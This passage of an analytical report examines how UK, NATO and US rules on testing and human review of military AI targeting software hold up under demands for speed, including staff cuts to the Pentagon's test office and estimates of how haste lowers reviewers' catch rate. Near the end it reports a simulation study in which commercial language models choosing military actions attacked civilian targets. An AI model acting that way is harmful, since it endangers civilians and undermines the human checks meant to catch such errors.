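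JSP 936 is weaker on human review than on retesting after an update, which is mandatory. The ministry requires an analysis showing that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. For individual outputs, it only recommends that a subject matter expert carry out additional checks where AI supports important or risky decisions, and it sets no minimum time for them. A headquarters that skipped these checks to keep up with a fast operation would be ignoring good practice but not breaking a rule.

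The ministry's risk ratings can also understate the risk when operations move quickly. Projects with critical or severe ethical risk need approval from the ministry's second permanent under-secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases from ministers. Less risky projects are approved at lower levels. Officials rate projects by residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a tool makes five serious errors in 100 recommendations and officials expect reviewers to catch four of them. The residual rate is one in 100. If the pace of operations means that reviewers catch only two, the real rate is three in 100, but the project keeps its original approval until somebody reassesses it. The ministry requires risk management throughout a system's life, so a conscientious manager would notice the change, provided someone measures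 how well the reviewers perform under pressure.

Another clause suggests that when AI replaces human decision-making, its supporters may argue that the risk is no greater than before. Matching the human level of risk is a fair standard where people already do the job well, but a low standard where they do it badly, as in the US Air Force experiment in which fewer than half of the human plans were viable.

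### Which document governs?

Neither the defence review nor JSP 936 contains a simple rule for choosing between speed and assurance. The closest is a clause in JSP 936 that says staff must resolve discrepancies with other Joint Service Publications in a way that doesn't undermine confidence in the policy on dependable AI. The clause doesn't mention defence reviews, and the ministry published it seven months before the review.

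The review recommends what the forces should achieve, and the government accepted all 62 of its recommendations, according to POST. JSP 936 sets out how ministry staff are to develop and use AI in that work. In a later report that also discusses carrying out the review, the UK Ministry of Defence called JSP 936 "the principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The review's recommendations on the targeting web contain no exemption from JSP 936. The better reading is therefore that JSP 936 governs how the web is built, and that the 2027 deadline doesn't by itself excuse anyone from its "must" requirements.

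But JSP 936 allows exceptions. The ministry accepts that some AI projects won't be able to meet every requirement, and lets them "tailor" the rules if they assess and manage the extra risk. It also accepts that ethical risks may need to be traded off against military effectiveness. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to ensure that the risks of such a trade-off are identified and managed.

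A unit might receive an improved target recogniser two weeks before it deploys, when full retesting takes three. It could deploy with the old version, delay, or seek to tailor the requirement, test the most dangerous failures first and record why the remaining risk was acceptable. In a war, the third choice might well be right if the old version was missing the missiles that were killing the unit's troops. JSP 936 requires someone to assess that risk and take responsibility for it. The decision then rests on the judgement of officials whose superiors also want the web delivered on time.

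The cover note to JSP 936 gives a further reason for caution about how much the rules achieve. In it, the ministry described them as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that couldn't yet comply were to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. JSP 936 is also policy rather than statute, so the ministry can revise it and intends to review it at least every two years.

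### NATO's six-month purchase

NATO bought its best-known decision software, a NATO version of the Maven Smart System, faster than it buys almost anything. The alliance's communications agency, NCIA, finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, and announced it three weeks later in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO told DefenseScoop that it had needed "only six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system".

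Six months measures fielding speed, but NATO officers justified buying Maven by its expected effect on decisions. *NATO to modernize warfighting capabilities with advanced AI-enabled system* quotes Gen. Markus Laubenthal, chief of staff at the alliance's military headquarters, who said the software would help it "leverage complex data, accelerate decision-making". Neither the six-month figure nor his remark specifies how fast decisions made with Maven had to be.

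NATO saved time by dealing only with Palantir. Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that a headquarters representative called the system "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". Use by nine countries is better evidence than a sales demonstration, and a competition might have delayed the software for years. But NATO gave up the chance to run rival products on the same problem and compare their errors. Being in service is also different from having passed a test, as the US experience of counting users has shown. Adm. Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, has since argued that Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir's technology, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. If so, NATO would have had little to compare in a competition, but it would also have little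 leverage if it later wanted Palantir to change something.

After the system was installed at two headquarters, Vice Adm. Morley told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Morley wanted AI to enhance decisions under clear constraints and urged care with the data going in and out. Morley was describing buying a system first and learning what it can do afterwards. That can be a good way to buy planning software, provided commanders don't rely on it for strikes before they understand where it fails.

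NATO had written principles to guide this learning. Since 2021 its AI strategy has required clear human responsibility for AI applications, along with testing and assurance "across their entire life cycle" within well-defined uses. The revised strategy of July 2024 listed among its desired outcomes the key elements of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) judged this much more detailed and directive than the brief suggestions of 2021. Shared testing could help members a good deal, because a small country may be unable to afford a realistic trial of its own.

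NATO's later Rapid Adoption Action Plan sets a deadline for that testing. NATO wants members to go from identifying a need to integrating a new product within 24 months, and to finish testing and integration within 12 months of finding a possible solution. Both limits apply only "in general", and the testing is incremental, so a buyer could test a planning tool on exercises first and on live operations later. But if a system fails in month 11 and the repair needs a three-month trial, the schedule gives its manager a reason to accept a shorter one. The 12-month limit is still far longer than the 30 days in which the Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new frontier models.

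NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) has adopted the older term "decision superiority". Its *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026) seeks AI to improve simulation, targeting support and wargaming on the alliance's existing AI platforms. It criticises linear processes and manual work, but its summary asks for better planning and execution without mentioning speed. A wargame can even lengthen planning, since staff have to play through what the enemy might do, though the extra time is worthwhile if the game exposes a bad plan before anyone carries it out.

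### Vandier's warning

Admiral Vandier made NATO's most direct case for keeping up at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he argued that AI was massively accelerating military decisions and that forces which fell behind risked being outmatched. He said analysis that had taken hours or days, such as processing large amounts of sensor data, now took seconds. He predicted that "the speed of operations will dramatically change", according to *La supervivencia del más rápido*, a report of his remarks reposted on the site of Argentina's defence university (UNDEF).

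The software in that example saves time on processing data, before anyone makes a decision. If software cuts six hours of image analysis to ten seconds, a commander could spend an extra hour checking the result and still act almost five hours sooner. Vandier's evidence therefore supports buying the software, but it doesn't show whether commanders should also deliberate for less time.

A year later, Admiral Vandier focused mostly on how quickly armies adapt. In Defense One's *NATO innovation chief* (2026), he argued that deterring Russia depends partly on proving that allies can field new technology as quickly as Russia can, because in Ukraine "the obsolescence is nearly immediate". At a conference run by NATO Allied Command Transformation in 2025, he had described several "loops" that must all accelerate in parallel. That idea is broader than Boyd's single loop of combat decisions, and it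 makes the warning harder to turn into a requirement, because faster purchasing and faster targeting call for different products.

By March 2026 Admiral Vandier had added a condition: "it's a question of speed, it's a question of making the right choices" (Defense News, *Europe must reinvent warfare for era of shocks, NATO's Vandier says*, 2026). He drew this conclusion from the Gulf states, which had spent heavily and still struggled to defend themselves against cheap Iranian drones and missiles.

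### Ukraine and Australia

British and NATO officials often cite Ukraine because it already has something like the system they want. Its DELTA software includes a module called Target Hub for planning and directing fire. POST reports that, according to Ukraine's digital ministry, DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. That figure is the throughput on the busiest days, and equals about 83 strikes an hour across the whole country. It isn't comparable with the US Army corps's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which also counted decisions to dismiss false targets.

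Counting successful strikes is a stricter measure than counting recommendations, because a strike only counts if it hits its target. But the figure doesn't include the number of attempts, how long each one took or how often troops hit the wrong target. It also doesn't isolate DELTA's effect from that of Ukraine's drones and their pilots. POST cautions that systems like DELTA differ from Britain's in structure and purpose.

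Australia's air force, by contrast, mainly sought better-educated people in its 2021 paper on decision superiority. Software companies can't supply them, which may be one reason this version of decision superiority rarely appears in solicitations.

### The demands side by side

The table compares British and NATO documents with American and Chinese ones. In each case, the firmest deadline is for equipment to arrive. Two cells for China are blank because the CSET study of military procurement quotes no such rules for targeting or decision software, though the Chinese military may have unpublished ones.

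| | Kind of speed praised | Measurable demand | Testing rule | Human-review rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mainly fielding speed; also decision speed, in programmes such as Agent Network | New frontier models deployable within 30 days of public release | National security AI must be reliable, robust and controllable | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force, in a directive that Trump ordered updated in June 2026 |
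| China | Decision speed, including slowing the opponent | Delivery often due three to six months after signing | | |
| Britain | Decision speed, and speed of learning and adapting | Targeting web delivered in 2027 | Old and new behaviour must be tested after an update | People must stay accountable and in control; expert checks on risky decisions are recommended |
| NATO | Decision speed and fielding speed | New products in service within 24 months, with testing and integration done in 12 | Testing and assurance throughout a system's life | Clear human responsibility |

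## What happens to testing before a system is fielded?

When a program has a firm delivery date but a vague performance standard, testing is the easiest step to shorten. The effect depends on which checks officials cut, because each catches different faults. The table shows what the main American checks might find in a hypothetical targeting tool.

| Check | Question | A fault it could catch | A fault it could miss |
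|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Does the tool meet its specification? | It recognises 80% of missile launchers when the contract requires 90% | Crews ignore its warnings when they are busy |
| Operational test | Can ordinary troops do their job with it in realistic conditions? | Operators overlook a warning when 40 alerts arrive at once | A contractor's account can open secret files |
| Certification | Does it meet a set standard, such as one for exchanging data? | The artillery computer misreads its coordinates | The coordinates are correct but belong to the wrong building |
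| Security authorisation | Is it safe enough to connect to this network? | An intruder could alter the target list | It mistakes ambulances for armoured cars |

The first two checks make up test and evaluation. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that operational testing is especially important because it shows whether a weapon will be useful in combat. A security authorisation, which the Pentagon calls an authorization to operate, mostly concerns the network, so a tool can pass it and still give bad advice.

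### Testing a model that changes every month

Older military AI usually did one task and stayed the same after delivery, so a thorough test could remain valid for years. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models have made this "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete, because they do many tasks and change constantly.

Suppose that before fielding a model, officials want 95 percent confidence that it makes serious errors in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a serious error would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at *n* = 299. Testers therefore need about 300 realistic cases with no serious errors. A headquarters that uses the model for 20 different tasks would need 6,000 cases. If an expert takes five minutes to mark each answer, the marking takes 500 hours, or about a month for three people.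 By then the vendor may have released a new version, and the old results don't automatically apply to it.

Automatically rerunning stored tests can cover part of this work. It is harder to automate tests of how officers behave with the new model, such as whether they still notice its mistakes now that it writes more persuasively.

Testers also cannot save much effort by checking one task and assuming that the model does the others equally well. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, models invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. Those models are out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, but the spread is a good reason to test each task separately.

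Kane and Chaudhry also think that squeezing evaluation into the Pentagon's 30-day deployment window could backfire. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators may learn not to trust it and work around it, and the department would get little use out of a model it had fielded quickly.

### "Blockers" and the Barrier Removal Board

The January 2026 Department of War memo deals with all of these checks under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers". In it, Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification", along with obstacles in contracting and hiring. He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

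Taken literally, this orders the removal of whatever gets in the way of testing, which could mean hiring more testers. But Hegseth ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw the checks themselves as barriers. His speech was just as ambiguous. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers to activities including data sharing and testing were "now treated as operational risks", and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

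Hegseth gave the job of waiving non-statutory requirements to the Barrier Removal Board. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board, which meets monthly and can refer other problems to the deputy secretary. Suppose a planning tool needs a 60-day trial under a service regulation and an operational test under a statute. The board could waive the trial and press for an earlier operational test, but it couldn't cancel the test unless the statute allowed a waiver.

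The department doesn't appear to have published any of the board's waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has mostly removed duplicate paperwork, which would be welcome, or has let untested tools into service. Even a short public list of the waived rules, with the reasons, would help settle this.

### The cut to the independent test office

The armed services run most of their own operational tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees those tests and gives Congress an independent account of the results. According to a letter to Hegseth from members of the House and Senate armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026), Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air defence gun failed in tests.

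Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office on 27 May 2025. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hurt the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth also ended its contractor support and projected savings of $300 million a year.

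Other counts of the staff differ. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, lists authorised civilian positions that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The lawmakers' letter, which cites the same audit, gives a starting figure of 126. By any of these counts, the office lost at least half its staff and later recovered some of its civilian positions.

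The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on GAO's table, the office had about three programmes per civilian position before the cut, nearly six just after it, and just under four by January 2026. These ratios are rough because the positions include administrative staff and exclude military officers. Some of the 92 programmes left the list for good reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation.

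The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, unfamiliar subjects, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They also worried that the services could use a fast buying route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some operational tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's firmest legal duty covers major programmes above certain cost thresholds, so decision software that grows out of a research contract, as Maven did, may be in use for years before that duty applies.

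Former officials disagreed about how much harm the staff cut would do. Some said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that it might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services would still run tests. Others, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, thought it could speed up fielding but remove independent oversight. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but Military Times notes that GAO didn't identify a case where this had happened. That is only mildly reassuring, because a smaller office is less likely to document such a case.

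The public also has less information than before. The lawmakers complained that by 31 July 2026 all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

### NSPM-11: assurance without delay

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gives testing more prominence than Hegseth's memo did. It makes "assurance" one of four pillars of national security AI policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", and defines robustness to include performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard. But under the adoption pillar, it tells the same agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without explaining how to tell whether a test is unnecessary.

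In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift away from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Klare also describes a 2 June executive order that lets developers voluntarily submit the most advanced models for government review before release. If military testers got access at that stage, they could start work before the 30-day period began.

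Kane and Chaudhry are more critical, objecting that the memorandum didn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. The first objection is only partly right. Trump gave the secretary of war (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until around 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI and write a joint strategy for managing its risks. But the objection is right about what matters most in practice, because nobody got the job of testing each new model before troops use it, or the power to hold back one that fails.

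Only Congress can appropriate money, so a presidential memorandum could not have provided funding by itself. Trump asked for a plan that included a test range for national security AI, "subject to the availability of appropriations". Until Congress pays for the range, agencies have to test with the staff and equipment they already have.

### Reviewing weapons, and software that isn't one

Lawyers and engineers check new weapons separately. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The lawyers ask, for example, whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering.

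Decision-support software doesn't fit easily into this process. In a hypothetical strike, a program ranks 100 buildings as possible targets, an officer approves one, and a jet bombs it. Lawyers reviewed the bomb years ago, and it hasn't changed. Because the program fires nothing, officials may treat it as ordinary information technology, even though its ranking largely determined which building the jet hit. A lawyer could argue that using such a program is a new "method of warfare" and needs a review, but that depends on how each government interprets the term.

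American policy on autonomous weapons has a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that suggests strikes falls outside that definition if an officer has to approve each one, however quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The models that change fastest may therefore be helping people choose targets without going through the directive's senior review.

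CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers a smaller update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in June how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a targeting recommendation. If a broader definition covered every program that contributes to a strike, however, senior officials might have to review weather and mapping software. A narrower definition could cover only software that nominates or ranks specific people or objects for attack.

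### The case for fielding sooner

Complaints that Pentagon approvals are too slow predate Hegseth's memo and come from people of different political views. In January 2024, under the Biden administration, the Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified 13 internal barriers to innovation in areas including security and acquisition. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the Pentagon's current approach, agree that the barriers it removed were "long overdue for removal". A security review may find very little when another office has already approved the same software on a similar network.

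Even GAO, the government's auditor, wants testing to move faster. In December 2025 it found that the Pentagon's test policies didn't consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing in rapid, repeated rounds. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department hadn't acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026. If testers join a project in its first month, they can find a fault while it is cheap to fix, and the final test may be shorter.

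Field use can also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. For example, a Maven algorithm did worse when the weather changed. A laboratory team could have tested for weather if someone had thought of it, but no team can foresee everything that will happen in a war.

Old equipment can also be dangerous, because troops waiting for a new counter-drone weapon still face drones. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance on the approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons, which *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) calls "historically lengthy".

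Suppose 100 drones a month attack a base. The current software misses 8 of them and a new version should miss 3, but there is a 10 percent chance that the new version has a hidden fault and misses 60 until engineers fix it a month later. The expected number of missed drones over six months is:

| Choice | First month | Next five months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field it now | 8.7 | 15 | 23.7 |
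| Test for one month, then field it | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Test for six months | 8 | 40 | 48 |

With these invented numbers, a month of testing that reliably finds the fault is about as bad as no testing, and six months is twice as bad. A more serious fault or a smaller improvement would change the result, but the example shows that slow approval can cause more deaths than the fault it is meant to catch.

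The example depends on the base noticing the fault within a month. That is a reasonable assumption for air defence, because a missed drone explodes where the operators can see it, but much less so for software that recommends strikes. If the software picks the wrong house, the bomb still hits its aim point, and the crew may record a success unless someone investigates who was inside. Feedback from the field works best for tools whose mistakes are obvious to their users. Tools for selecting targets need more testing beforehand, or a serious effort to investigate strikes afterwards.

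### What was still in force in late 2026

Congress has written several rules on military testing and AI into law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes many of those in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* describes another, section 1512. The table lists the main rules. The numbered sections come from the act for fiscal year 2026.

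| Rule | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 139 | The test office must give Congress an unclassified version of its reports | Continuing |
| Section 904 | The Pentagon must request enough money for the office to do its legal duties | Every budget |
| Section 1061 | The Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, and why | Within 30 days of a waiver |
| Section 1512 | The Pentagon must review how it secures its AI systems | Due 31 August 2026 |
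| Section 1513 | The Pentagon must write a security framework for AI, covering risks such as data poisoning | Status report due 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1533 | A Pentagon team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, then assess major systems | June 2027 and January 2028 |
| Section 1535 | A senior committee must propose policy for advanced AI | Report due 31 January 2027 |

Section 1533 comes closest to a general testing law for military AI, but it is slow and leaves a lot out. The Pentagon doesn't have to finish its first assessments until two years after Hegseth's memo, and a vendor could replace its model many times before then. Congress also set no minimum performance standard. It defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which would easily include Maven. A targeting tool used by a 20-person cell wouldn't qualify, though its errors could be far more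 serious than a popular chatbot's. Basumallik and colleagues note that it is unclear how far the framework applies to smaller systems.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* contains the main rules for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. A monthly update wouldn't necessarily trigger a review, but someone has to judge whether each change is large enough. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Because the directive isn't a statute, the Barrier Removal Board might claim the power to waive it too, though Congress would still have to be told.

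Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive expired around 3 September 2026. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. It is hard to judge how well the directive works because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

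Congress has considered putting more of these rules into law. The House draft of the 2027 defence act would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people responsible for each use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft goes further, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would make the directive's review process law, require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository for failures and near misses. These were committee drafts, and the final text could differ. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such protections (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

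The Senate draft would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

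## How much human checking survives a speed requirement?

When testers miss a fault, the people who check a system's recommendations have to catch it. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. An officer can approve a target in one second, but checking it takes longer, and simple division shows how much time there is:

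*review time per target = reviewers on duty × seconds available ÷ number of targets*

The table assumes 20 reviewers on duty at all times.

| Pace | A target arrives every | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86.4 seconds | 28.8 person-minutes |
| 5,000 in 24 hours | 17.3 seconds | 5.8 person-minutes |
| 1,000 in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 person-seconds |

US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). The 5,000 is the reported daily figure for Maven, and the XVIII Airborne Corps' goal is 1,000 decisions an hour. The staffing of 20 people is only an assumption, based on the size of the corps' targeting cell in exercises. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock would take about 60 on eight-hour shifts. The first row isn't an estimate of how long anyone spent on a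 target in Iran, because staff can examine first-day targets weeks before a war starts.

Everyone who reviews a target shares the time available for it. If an analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist split that time equally, each has 9.6 minutes at the slowest pace and 24 seconds at the fastest. Reviewers can spend less time on easy targets and more on the rest. If 900 of the 1,000 recommendations in an hour are easy, such as a tank in open desert, and take 20 seconds each, the team has nine minutes for each of the other 100. Sorting makes a high pace much easier to defend, as long as the sorting is right, because a school that the software labels "easy" would also get 20 seconds.

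Some checks also require waiting, however many people are on duty. In *Decision Time*, an analysis of automated decisions in civilian life, Susser (2022) points out that the evidence for a judgement may not exist yet when a computer is ready to make it. For example, a threat on social media may turn out to be a joke once friends' later posts appear. In targeting, an analyst might watch a house for two hours to see whether children come out. At 1,000 targets an hour, a two-hour watch on each would mean watching 2,000 places at once, and few forces have that many drones available.

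### How many errors get through?

Let *N* be the number of targets that the software recommends, *e* the share that it recommends wrongly, and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The number of errors that get past review is

*N × e × (1 − d)*

If the software gets 10 percent of 1,000 targets wrong, it makes 100 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of those errors miss 20. If haste halves their catch rate to 40 percent, they miss 60. These values are illustrative, but haste could triple the number of wrongful strikes in this way without any change in the software.

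Now raise throughput fivefold, to 5,000 targets. To keep the missed errors at 20, *e* × (1 − *d*) has to fall to a fifth of its original value. Several combinations would do it:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch (*d*) | Highest tolerable error share (*e*) |
|---|---|
| 96% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 60% | 1% |
| 40% | 0.67% |

A tool that makes errors a fifth as often would be good enough, provided that reviewers still catch 80 percent of them. That may be difficult, because the errors that remain in a good tool are likely to be subtle, like the ones an Air Force general described in machine-written battle plans, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people had more lapses of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying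 accuracy. If the catch rate fell from 80 to 60 percent, reviewers would miss 40 of the better tool's errors at the higher pace, twice as many as they missed with the old tool at the lower one.

Software can also free time for checking by taking over other work. Drew Cukor says that before Maven, staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. At that rate, the 28.8 minutes in the first table would include only 52 seconds of analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same team could handle 5,000 targets a day and analyse each for nearly six minutes. Even at 1,000 an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each, 20 more than before. So a much faster process can include more human judgement than a slow one, though the comparison may mainly show how little analysis people managed in the past.

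Saving time helps reviewers only if commanders let them use it. Henley's figures suggest a saving of about 18 minutes per plan in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment. But in the US Department of War's account of DASH 2, Col. John Ohlund said the tools' output gives commanders "options to execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", and pursuing those options could use up the time saved.

Whether a faster pace causes more wrongful strikes over a whole war depends partly on whether the target list grows. If a force attacks in one day the same 5,000 targets it would otherwise have attacked in five, it carries out the same number of wrongful strikes sooner, as long as *e* and *d* hold steady. If the extra capacity leads it to attack targets it would otherwise have left alone, the total rises.

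There is little public evidence about *e* in real targeting systems. According to Breaking Defense, Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but that experiment scored plans for viability, and a viable plan can still target the wrong building. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three commercial language models chose the military actions. All three attacked civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Those models are now old and had no human reviewer, so the results can't be used to estimate Maven's error rate. They suggest the choice of model could change *e* almost fourfold, which would matter more than the drop in the catch rate from 80 to 40 percent.

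### Cadets against the public

People often miss a machine's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept its recommendation despite contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues tested for this bias in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds the cadet then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The recommendations were wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

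The main analysis covers the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time, against 18.2 percent for the public. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, don't overlap. In the formula, *d* would be about 92 percent for cadets and 82 percent for the public. Both figures probably overstate what reviewers would catch, because the study counts only people who changed their answer. It leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, and they would let the error through too.

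Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training explains the gap, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. They also identified the planes correctly in 77 percent of practice rounds, against the public's 52 percent. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores. But a person's background in AI didn't predict mistakes once the analysis controlled for who was a cadet, so military training in general may matter more than a course about AI.

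Cadets also trusted the adviser more when they were told it had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but doing so didn't help the cadets because the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions. Cuts to testing could cause the same problem in a real headquarters if officers keep trusting a "tested" label that no longer means much.

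The public's answers came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A moderate background may therefore make people more suggestible, although switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. People switched more in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and better-hidden aircraft features, so the survey can't isolate the effect of haste.

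### What a timer does

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of time pressure. Its 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI's advice was wrong in 20 percent of cases and second-best in another 20 percent. Some participants saw a clock that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle but didn't enforce it. Some saw the AI's advice before answering, and others had to give their own answer first.

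| Condition | Seconds per puzzle | Followed bad advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| Advice first, timer | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| Own answer first, timer | 55 | 44% | 76% |
| No AI, no timer | 86 | | 66% |
| No AI, timer | 44 | | 51% |

When people saw the advice before answering, the timer cut the catch rate *d* from 59 to 41 percent. For 1,000 targets, 10 percent of them errors, missed errors would rise from 41 to 59, a smaller effect than if the catch rate had halved. When people committed to an answer before seeing the advice, *d* fell only from 64 to 56 percent.

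The experiment is also good evidence for using AI under time pressure. Adding a timer lowered accuracy by 15 points among people without AI advice, but by only 3 points among people who had it. People with a timer and an unreliable assistant did better than people with neither. A headquarters that really has to decide in a minute is probably right to want the software, even though its staff will miss more of the software's errors than they would with more time.

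Unhurried participants who saw the advice first took 76 seconds per puzzle, with everything they needed on one screen. That is slightly more than the 72 seconds each person would have per target if a team of 20 divided up 1,000 targets an hour.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues found that a timer did not significantly increase reliance on bad advice (51 percent without it, 56 percent with it). Each person alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and those who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was removed. If soldiers behave the same way, a staff that always trains for speed may not slow down for a target that deserves more time.

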